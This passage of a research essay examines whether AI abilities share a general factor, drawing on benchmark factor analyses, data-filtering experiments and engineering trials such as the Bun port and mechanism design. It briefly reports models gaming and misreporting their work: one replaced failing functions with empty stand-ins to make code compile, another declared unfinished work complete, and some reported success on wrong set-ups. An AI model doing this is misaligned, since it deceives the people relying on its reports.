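| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% | Too small to count (about 7%) |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79% | None under his rule |

Zhu's 96 entries include a few models more than once, at different settings. Krakauer's small second component separates school arithmetic and programming from competition mathematics and difficult science. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* also found one large component and a borderline second one. Models that score highly on the second are good at agentic tasks but weaker at vision and mathematics. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.79 between tests from the same category, and the median for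 tests from different categories was not much lower, at 0.68.

The number of factors a study finds depends partly on its method. Zhu cites one study that found three factors in 29 models and another that found eight in 60 using a looser rule for how many to keep. The *ADELE technical blog* on AI evaluation adds that such an analysis can reveal the structure of abilities only if the tests cover most of the relevant ones. Psychologists took decades to assemble such tests for people, and AI may need different ones.

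As a further check, Zhu predicted how models would do on each of four tests of paid work from their results on other tests. A simple average of each model's other scores explained 77% of the variation, and three factors explained 81%. The other tests therefore contain a little information that one overall score misses, although three factors did no better than the average with some prediction methods.

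Krakauer argues that the general factor is already breaking up. In his data it explained 92% of the variation among models from 2023 and early 2024 but only 64% among those released after September 2024, though the later group has just four models. After subtracting the general factor, he also finds that seven of the ten remaining correlations between tests are negative, with an average of −0.24, which he interprets as a sign of specialisation beneath the general ability. But the subtraction would produce most of this negative correlation even without specialisation. All five tests contribute almost equally to the factor, so what remains of each model's five scores has to add up to roughly zero. Five quantities that vary equally and add up to zero always have an average correlation of −0.25.

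### Bigger models get more of everything

Scores on tests of different abilities might correlate across AI models even if the abilities share no common core. In the same way, the numbers of cookery books and law books correlate strongly across libraries because larger libraries have more of both, which doesn't show that the subjects have anything in common. Newer and larger models have usually seen more text on every subject, and their developers have worked harder on every well-known test. Epoch AI notes that models separated by years differ on almost any task.

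Release date alone could produce much of the correlation between tests. It accounts for between 47% and 72% of the variation on each of Krakauer's five tests, so two tests with nothing else in common would still correlate at between 0.47 and 0.72. The average correlation was 0.82. After Krakauer removed the trend over time, it was still 0.71, and the largest component explained 77% of the variation, down from 90%.

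When Zhu made a similar adjustment, the largest factor's share of the variation that the tests have in common fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the data are also compatible with a slight rise or a fall of over 30 points. Zhu reports that when Kearns (2026) adjusted for model size instead, in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, the average correlation between tests fell from 0.64 to 0.48.

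Much of the correlation therefore remains after these adjustments, but they can't account for every difference between models. Two models of the same size and date may differ in the quality of their training data, and better data could help with each subject separately. More factor analyses of the same kind are unlikely to settle whether the abilities share a common core. Researchers need to change one ability and see what happens to the others.

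### Leaving one subject out of training

Several teams have removed a subject from a model's pretraining text. Most hope to make models safer, for example by keeping them from learning about biological weapons, but their experiments also test how abilities depend on each other. If a model learns each subject separately, it should not know the removed subject and should be slow to learn it later. If subjects share a core, the model can learn that core from the remaining text, so it should either work out some of the removed subject or learn it quickly from a little text.

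In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) built a classifier that marks individual tokens as medical, then trained models with up to 1.8 billion weights without letting them learn from those tokens. The largest models scored close to chance on two medical exams and often answered ordinary health questions with fluent nonsense, such as the claim that bone cysts are a kind of bacteria. Their biology scores fell slightly, and their scores in other sciences and in the humanities did not change.

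The models did not infer the missing medical knowledge from the rest of their training data. When all medical tokens were hidden, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with less than 1/7,000 of the computing power. This gap widened as the models grew, because ordinary models improved at medicine much faster than filtered ones. Removing whole medical documents was far less effective, producing only about a 30-fold gap in computing power, because other documents also contain a lot of medical text. Similarly, GPT-2 had earlier learned some basic French from phrases scattered through English pages.

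Medicine may be an unfair test of inference because much of it consists of facts that nobody could deduce. A brilliant physicist who had never heard of penicillin could not work out what it treats, but could learn medicine from books. A fairer question is therefore how much teaching the filtered models needed.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this with larger models of 6.9 billion weights. They removed text about hazardous biology by discarding documents that contained at least two words from a list. The stricter version of this filter removed about 8% of the pretraining documents. They saw no loss in unrelated abilities. When they then tried to teach the models the missing material, using 305 million tokens of scientific papers, the models resisted learning it for up to 10,000 training steps.

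That is less than 0.06% of the 550 billion tokens the models had already trained on, but more than Patel's estimate of everything a person hears and reads by adulthood. Biology students learn their subject from far less. These models had broad knowledge but did not learn well, at least when learning means changing their weights.

The filtered models did much better when given the relevant information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the summaries of biology papers and showed the models the matching summary with each one. The models did well, even though they lacked the knowledge to answer without it. What they had learned from other subjects let them read and use a passage on one that was nearly absent from their training. Advocates of a common core would expect this, although the researchers had designed the questions to be trivial for any non-expert who had the summary.

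A model's factual knowledge of one subject is largely separate from its knowledge of others, but its ability to understand a passage carries over between subjects. Both results come from small models, and a modern one might infer much more on its own. Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed less retraining, relative to their original training, to catch up on medicine, which suggests that relearning gets easier with scale.

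### Strong in one field and weak in another

These experiments are encouraging for anyone who wants an AI that is excellent at chemistry but ignorant of nerve agents. Medicine and biology were different enough that a developer could remove most of one and keep most of the other. Filtering the training data also removes knowledge more durably than suppressing it after training. When O'Brien and colleagues trained their models further on ordinary Wikipedia text, the suppressed models quickly recovered what they knew about hazardous biology, but the models trained on filtered data did not.

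Developers can make the knowledge even harder to acquire. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) interrupted pretraining with steps that pushed the model to predict medical text badly. A model with a billion weights then needed over 20 times as much medical text to reach an ordinary model's level on such text as it did after filtering alone. Stronger suppression also somewhat harmed the model's other knowledge, though this trade-off improved as models grew.

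But nobody has shown that the same approach works for abilities that consist mostly of reasoning. A filter can find the names of diseases, but finding every passage that teaches a model how people can be persuaded would be much harder, since novels, news reports and emails are full of them. Removing them all would also damage many of the model's other abilities. Yudkowsky doubted that an AI superb at designing molecular machines would understand humans no better than people do, and this evidence doesn't show that he was wrong.

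Filtering a model's training data also limits it less if the model has a search tool, because it can then read about the missing subject, as the models did with the summaries. As models get better at learning from what they read during a task, gaps in their training will limit them less. An AI can therefore most easily be strong in one field and weak in another when it learns poorly or when its developers control what it can read.

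AI abilities are already uneven, even when no one has removed subjects from its training. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel argue that AI will have what they call "strange intelligence", a mix of superhuman and subhuman abilities, often within a single field, in patterns unlike ours. A system may therefore be very intelligent overall even if it makes a mistake no child would make, and doing brilliantly on an IQ test may not mean it can do much else. They see general intelligence as success at many goals in many environments, and they argue that reducing it to one number requires arbitrary choices.

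Suppose one system scores 90 in mathematics and 30 in handling objects, while another scores 60 in both. If the two subjects count equally, both systems average 60. If mathematics counts for 70%, the first system's average rises to 72, and if it counts for 30%, it falls to 48, while the second system's stays at 60. Facts about the systems don't determine which weights to use. Chilson and Schwitzgebel add that human priorities are a poor guide, because people can't detect electric fields in water or calculate a hundred digits of pi in their heads, and don't consider these inabilities failings.

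The best reply is that weights matter only when each system is better than the other at something important. A system that is better at almost everything scores higher under almost any weighting, and the factor analyses suggest that strong AI models often have this kind of lead over weak ones. In those cases, a single score is a rough but useful summary. It is much less useful for comparing a person with a machine, because their strengths differ more.

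But the strong general factor doesn't refute Chilson and Schwitzgebel. Researchers usually rescale every test before such an analysis so that the average model scores zero, which removes information about which tests are hard for AI in general. If every model were very good at law and very bad at folding laundry, the analysis could still find one dominant factor. AI models can therefore closely resemble each other and still all have a mix of strengths and weaknesses that would be strange in a human.

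A machine's strange mix of strengths and weaknesses is also weak evidence against a common core. People evolved specialised abilities for walking, throwing and recognising faces, as well as whatever gives them general intelligence. A machine could have general intelligence without those specialised abilities, and so fail at things any toddler can do. Some gaps also close quickly, as the one on ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar games did during 2026.

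## Engineering as the test case

Engineering is a demanding test of breadth because it combines calculation with judgement about people, materials and money. It is unclear whether a machine that excels at mathematics but fails at things toddlers can do could design a bridge.

### What engineers have to do

Suppose a village asks an engineer for a way across its stream. She first has to turn the request into a specification, a list of requirements that a design can meet or fail, so she finds out how many people will cross at once, how high the stream floods and what the village can pay. Then she predicts how a design will behave. Under the same load, a wooden beam twice as deep bends an eighth as much but uses twice the wood, so she has to weigh stiffness against cost. She tests the design, and if it fails, she works out why. A bridge may sway because its beams are too thin, a joint is loose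 or people's footsteps match its natural frequency.

*Self-Improving CAD Generation Agents with Finite Element Analysis as Feedback* (2026) describes mechanical design as a similar loop. An engineer draws a precise part in computer-aided design (CAD) software, looks at it from every side, judges how it will respond to a load and revises it. Finite-element analysis can automate some of the checking. It divides the part into many small pieces and calculates the part's stresses, how far it moves and the load at which it buckles. The analysis doesn't supply the design requirements, so the researchers assembled 50 design briefs with ones that a program can check, such as a tube 25.4 millimetres across.

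| Part of the work | What a program can score | What still takes judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a specification | Whether each requirement is measurable | Whether these are the right requirements |
| Predicting physical behaviour | Agreement with a trusted simulation | Whether the simulation leaves out something important |
| Trading off aims | The total, once someone has set the weights | How much each aim should count |
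| Testing | Whether the design passes | Whether the tests cover real use |
| Finding a fault | Whether the repaired design passes | Whether the repair removed the cause |

Developers can train a model directly on any task a program can score, so practice environments suit some parts of engineering much better than others. For example, a model can more easily practise stiffening a beam in a bridge design than finding out that villagers expect to drive cattle across the bridge.

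### Specialists and generalists in the same contests

Programming contests set the same problems for every entrant, which makes it easier to compare a specialised system with a general one. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares three of the company's systems. The first, o1, was a general reasoning model. For the second, o1-ioi, OpenAI trained a copy of o1 further on programming and gave it a hand-designed strategy for the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), the leading programming contest for school pupils. The third, o3, was a later general model that didn't use the strategy.

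The strategy divided each problem into parts, and o1-ioi wrote 10,000 programs for each part. It also wrote test inputs, ran the programs on them and grouped those that gave the same outputs. The system then ranked the groups using a formula that OpenAI had tuned on earlier contests, and submitted up to 50 programs per problem.

| System | Rating on the contest site Codeforces | IOI 2024 points out of 600 |
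|---|---|---|
| o1 | 1673 | – |
| o1-ioi, without the full strategy | 1807 | 156 |
| o1-ioi, with the full strategy | 2214 | 213 |
| o3 | 2724 | 396 |

Specialising o1 raised its rating by 541 points, 407 of which came from the strategy. The later general model added another 510. Under the usual formula for such ratings, a contestant with a 510-point lead finishes ahead about 95% of the time. OpenAI also found that o1-ioi would have scored 362 if it could have submitted 10,000 programs per problem, and a gold medal took about 360. It had therefore written good enough programs but failed to select them.

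OpenAI reports that o3 learned to do some of this checking itself. On hard problems, it often wrote a second program that was slow but simple and compared its answers with the fast program's, a step nobody had designed for it.

This is a striking result for general training, but the comparison isn't even. OpenAI trained o3 with far more computing power than o1, and ran it on the olympiad problems after the contest, whereas o1-ioi had competed live. OpenAI also drew 1,024 programs from o3 for each problem and submitted the 50 that had taken the most computation. o3 did without the hand-written strategy, but its training almost certainly included a great deal of programming, so it was a generalist only in the sense that it could do many other things too. Hand-written strategies can still help a weaker model. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi,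 Ficek and colleagues (2025) used similar sampling, grouping and ranking to bring a freely available model up to gold-medal level.

Mathematics followed the same pattern. In 2024 Google DeepMind tested two specialised systems on the problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. AlphaGeometry 2 did only geometry, and AlphaProof wrote proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Together they solved four of the six problems and scored 28 points, one point short of a gold medal. People had to translate the problems into a formal language first, and some solutions took up to three days. A year later, an experimental OpenAI model and a version of Google's Gemini each scored 35 points, working from the original English text within the pupils' time limit.

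Those language models were also partly specialised. Google DeepMind said it had given Gemini a collection of good solutions and some general hints on olympiad problems, and had trained it further on proofs. The contest's coordinators marked Gemini's answers, whereas OpenAI recruited former medallists to mark its model's.

Specialized models still lead where a task always has the same form and the relevant data isn't mostly text. AlphaFold, for example, predicts protein structures far better than a general language model working alone. But a general model can run AlphaFold when a task requires a structure, just as an engineer runs a simulation, so the specialized model's lead limits the general model less than it seems to.

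### Porting Bun

Software is the branch of engineering where direct training is easiest, because a computer can run the product at once. The most impressive project of 2026 with a detailed public account is the translation of Bun, a program that runs and tests JavaScript code. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Sumner, who created Bun, used an early version of Claude Fable 5 to translate it from the programming language Zig to Rust. The original had 535,496 lines, not counting comments. Up to 64 copies of the model worked at once, and the new version passed all the tests after 11 days. At Anthropic's public prices, the work would have cost about $165,000, or 31 cents per original line. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed a year.

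The project supplied much of what engineers usually have to produce. The old program was a complete specification, since anyone unsure what the new one should do could check the old one. Bun also had tests with over a million individual checks, written in neither Zig nor Rust, so they worked on both versions. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) calls this a crucial factor. The Rust compiler helped by listing about 16,000 errors for the copies to work through.

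Sumner supplied a good deal of judgement. He spent three hours discussing with the model how to translate common patterns, and turned the results into a guide. He tried the method on three files before starting on all 1,448. For each change, one copy of the model wrote the code and at least two others looked for mistakes. When he asked for code that compiled, the model replaced failing functions with empty stand-ins, so he changed the instructions.

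The tests missed some faults. Sumner lists 19 known ones that the translation introduced, all since fixed. One came from a check that looks almost the same in both languages. Zig always carries out the instruction inside the check, but Rust skips it in the version that users receive. A feature depended on that instruction, so it broke for users but still worked for the developers. Even so, the new version was good enough for Anthropic to use in Claude Code, its programming tool, where Willison found the names of 563 Rust files.

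Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025, and he compares the port with a human project that nobody ran. More importantly, a translation leaves out the first step of engineering, deciding what to build. The port shows how much a heavily trained model can do when the specification and tests already exist. It provides very little evidence about transfer, because developers probably train these models on programming more than on any other work.

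### Rockets, mechanisms and circuits

Results outside software are weaker, and few studies include people for comparison. *LLMs for Engineering* (Simonds, 2025) compared several language models with one expert, who had several years' experience of university rocket competitions. The expert and the models designed rockets in a simulator, choosing the motor, body, fins and parachutes, and revised their designs after seeing the results.

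In the first task, half the score was for reaching a target altitude and the rest was for strength, cost, drift and a soft landing. Claude 3.7 began at 63 points and the expert at 44. By the fifth attempt the expert had reached 76.6, while Claude levelled off at 75.7 even with 30 attempts. In a harder task, which was mostly about landing near a chosen spot, the expert began ahead of the models and reached 91.6, while the best model reached 71.8. In both tasks the models learned less from each result than the expert did. Chollet's definition of intelligence is meant to expose this weakness, though a comparison with one expert is weak evidence.

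Simonds then trained a much smaller model, with 7 billion weights, by reinforcement learning on the rocket tasks. He reports that it beat both the large models and the expert, landing a rocket within 12 metres of a target 5.7 kilometres away. However, the simulator's predictions of peak altitude can differ from real flights by almost 2%, or about 60 metres on a 3,000-metre flight, so some of the model's precision may apply only to the simulator. The result is still an unusually clear example of direct training, because the model practised the same task Simonds judged it on.

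Newer models can design mechanisms with moving parts. In *Can It Actually Work?*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked models to design 46 kinds of mechanism, including clamps, locks and an alarm clock, without telling them how the mechanisms should work inside. A design passed only if it did everything required in simulation and its parts didn't collide. The researchers varied how much help the models received.

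| Help given | GPT-6 Astra's successes | Grok 4.6's successes |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements only | 1 of 46 | 3 of 46 |
| Requirements and a simulator | 8 | 10 |
| Prepared tests, reporting only pass or fail | 0 | 8 |
| Prepared tests, with measurements and reasons for failure | 22 | 19 |
| The same, but the designing model could not see images | 20 | 18 |

Astra's score of zero includes runs that it ended early, so the score understates how much pass-or-fail results help. But the rise from 8 to 22 is informative, because Astra had a simulator both times and the difference was a set of tests that covered the whole job and explained each failure. When it chose its own tests for the alarm clock, it checked the timekeeping and the striker separately but never checked that someone could set the alarm, let it ring and stop it while the clock kept time. One of the clock's wheels also ran into the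 alarm lever.

The models could often repair a fault once it was identified. Claude Fable 5.1 designed a gripper that picked up an object, but the object tipped over on release, so the gripper closed on empty space at the next attempt. The model widened the gripping pads and the rest the object stood on, and reduced the force. The second grip then held. Of the four models in the main comparison, Fable solved the most mechanisms, but it solved only five of the 15 most complex ones.

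Gao, Qu and colleagues (2026) built *EngiWorld*, a set of 1,301 tasks in 26 professional programs, covering six fields including circuits. They tested seven models on 306 of the tasks, and the best, Claude Opus 5, scored 44.7 out of 100. All seven scored zero on 129 tasks. The models did worst at preparing instructions for cutting machines, where none scored above 12.5. *CADWorld* (2026), with 200 mechanical tasks, also reports a substantial gap between current models and reliable automation.

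Models had particular trouble moving work between programs. When a task prescribed a sequence of programs, they succeeded in only 6 of 168 attempts. In one failure, a drawing lost its scale when the model moved it to another program. Four of these tasks also had a version with the same engineering goal but a free choice of software. Models failed all 28 attempts at the prescribed versions but succeeded in 13 of 28 attempts at the free versions. A low score on such a test may therefore reflect trouble with the software more than ignorance of engineering. But some failures plainly involved poor engineering judgement. In most of its failures, GPT-5.6 Sol declared the work finished, and one model reported that it had met every requirement after giving a mounting hole the wrong role.

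Gao and colleagues' main results include no human scores, so we can't tell how far 44.7 is from a working engineer's score. An engineer who knows one of the 26 programs well might also do badly in most of the others.

*AI agents can redesign engineering parts* (2026) reports a more specialised trial, in which a general model redesigned a magnesium stent, a small mesh tube that holds an artery open. The model could change about 1,650 values in the design but had only 15 simulations. Testing each value separately would have taken one simulation per value, so the model instead chose its changes based on where the part was under strain. It cut the strain measure by a third, for $19 in model fees. Tosca, a specialised industrial optimiser, cut it by only a tenth from the same starting design, but did better when refining a design the model had already changed. A person still had to set up the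 simulation, because weaker models accepted wrong set-ups and reported success.

### How far apart the domains are

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) compares progress across nine existing benchmarks by how long the tasks take people. In early 2025 the horizons for software, contest mathematics and science questions were roughly 50 to 200 minutes. The horizons for operating a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter. Most horizons were doubling every two to six months, but the one for self-driving cars was doubling about every 20 months.

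A fifty-fold gap is about 5.6 doublings. At four months per doubling, computer use was about 23 months behind software, which agrees with METR's estimate of two years. At the rate of self-driving cars, closing the same gap would take more than nine years. None of the nine benchmarks covered mechanical, civil or electrical engineering, so we don't know which rate fits those fields better. METR also warns that benchmark tasks are usually easier than real ones, because tasks that are cheap to run and score are easy to train on.

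Even a model with a long time horizon in engineering might not be able to replace an engineer. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares the time horizon to the work of a new employee who doesn't yet know the project. An engineer who has maintained the same bridge for ten years can do much more in eight hours than a newcomer.

### Theorems and nanomachinery

In 2021 Yudkowsky told Ngo that proving the Riemann Hypothesis and designing nanomachinery are "legitimately different orders of problem". He meant nanomachinery that factories made of proteins could build, and he thought only this kind of work could decisively change the world's situation.

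AI has since improved very fast at mathematics. FrontierMath's hardest tier has research-level problems whose answers a computer can check. The best model scored about 5% on it in July 2025. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems in September 2026. In October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026). One manuscript is about a region where the Riemann zeta function has no zeros. It is related to the Riemann Hypothesis but doesn't prove it.

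Some of these results are more secure than others. Many of the manuscripts come with proofs in Lean, which outsiders can check by computer, although a mathematician still has to confirm that the Lean statement matches the paper's claim. OpenAI warns that the results without Lean proofs could contain errors. Until other mathematicians have checked those results, they remain claims by the company that built the model. The same caution applies to OpenAI's September claim about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow.

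The order of events so far doesn't favour Yudkowsky or Ngo over the other. AI has reached research mathematics, and there is no public sign that it can design the nanomachinery Yudkowsky described. This fits his ordering, but Ngo also expected theorem-proving early.

The reason for the order is less clear. Nanomachinery may need deeper thought, as Yudkowsky believes, or it may just be harder to check. A model can attempt a proof thousands of times and learn which attempts worked, but to test a molecular machine, someone has to build it or trust a simulation of how its atoms move. The mechanism experiments suggest that checking matters a lot, because better tests and explanations nearly tripled Astra's successes without changing the model.

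Astra solved nearly all of FrontierMath's hardest problems but fewer than half of the mechanisms. This gap may not count against a common core, since few professors of mathematics could design a working winch in CAD software in three hours. By human standards, Astra may be unusually good at both mathematics and mechanical design.

### Training, transfer or recall

A model may succeed at an engineering task because its developers trained it on similar tasks, because skills from other work carried over, or because it recalled a published solution. Only the second explanation bears directly on whether training in one field can produce ability in another.

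One of Zhang and colleagues' tasks shows how hard it is to tell these apart. It requires a table that stops at four positions while its handle turns steadily. Engineers have long done this with a Geneva drive, in which a pin on a turning crank enters a slot in a wheel, moves the wheel a quarter-turn and leaves it at rest until the next pass. If the centres of the crank and wheel are 100 millimetres apart, the pin must be about 70.7 millimetres from the crank's centre (100 × sin 45°). A model could succeed by combining what it had read about the device, geometry it had learned elsewhere and practice at assembling similar parts.

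Someone with full access to the training data could begin to separate them by counting the practice tasks that involved mechanisms, searching the text for Geneva drives and training another copy without either. AI companies rarely publish enough for outsiders to do this. A company may check that the test problems were absent from training, as OpenAI did for its programming contests, but the model may still have practised on similar ones, as with ARC-AGI-3. This can also happen when the test was written after the model's training ended.

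Researchers can still test for recall by changing the task. If they forbid the Geneva drive, a model that depends on recalling it should do much worse, while one that understands how to turn steady motion into stops and starts should find another way. They could also make friction in the simulator grow unusually fast with speed. But a model that has practised on many varied mechanisms might pass both tests, so these changes are better at detecting recall than at distinguishing practice from transfer.

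### A cleaner test

Clockwork would be a good subject for a cleaner test. It is a small field with its own vocabulary, and it relies on ordinary mechanics, so a learner who had never read about it could in principle work out much of it.

Researchers would pretrain two versions of a model on the same text, but remove explanations of how clocks and watches work from one version's text. The filters that Rathi and Radford used to remove medical text show that this is possible. The researchers would then make two copies of each version and train one copy of each further on mathematics. None of the four copies would practise designing mechanisms. The researchers would then give all four new design problems, such as a device that uses a falling weight to release a ball every 90 seconds. A simulator would score the designs, and the researchers would build a sample of them to check the simulator.

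The researchers would also control the amount of practice. They could measure each copy before it attempts any clockwork, and again after 100 attempts with feedback. Adults who know school physics but have never studied mechanisms would get the same explanations, number of attempts and feedback, plus help using the software. These invented scores show how to read the results.

| Learner | Score before practice | Score after 100 attempts |
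|---|---|---|
| No clockwork text, no extra mathematics | 5% | 10% |
| No clockwork text, extra mathematics | 15% | 45% |
| Clockwork text, no extra mathematics | 40% | 50% |
| Clockwork text and extra mathematics | 55% | 70% |
| Human novices | 10% | 50% |

Here, reading about clockwork adds 35 points before practice, mostly because the model can draw on human solutions. Without that reading, mathematics adds only 10 points at first but 35 after practice, so it mainly makes the model a better learner. The copy with extra mathematics but no clockwork text would also learn about as fast as the novices. If it needed 100,000 attempts to reach 45% instead, the mathematics would have carried over much less usefully, and the model would still be a poor learner by human standards.

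The test would show whether narrow training helps a broad learner master a new field. It could not show that mathematics alone is enough to produce an engineer, because the filtered models would still have read about physics, tools and thousands of other subjects. The novices would also have an advantage, since they have spent their lives handling objects. Testing models as large as today's best would be expensive, and smaller ones might fail at everything. Researchers could run the test at several sizes to see whether the benefit of mathematics grows with the model. They should also repeat it with a field less like geometry, such as land drainage, where engineers have to cope with uneven soil and unpredictable rain.
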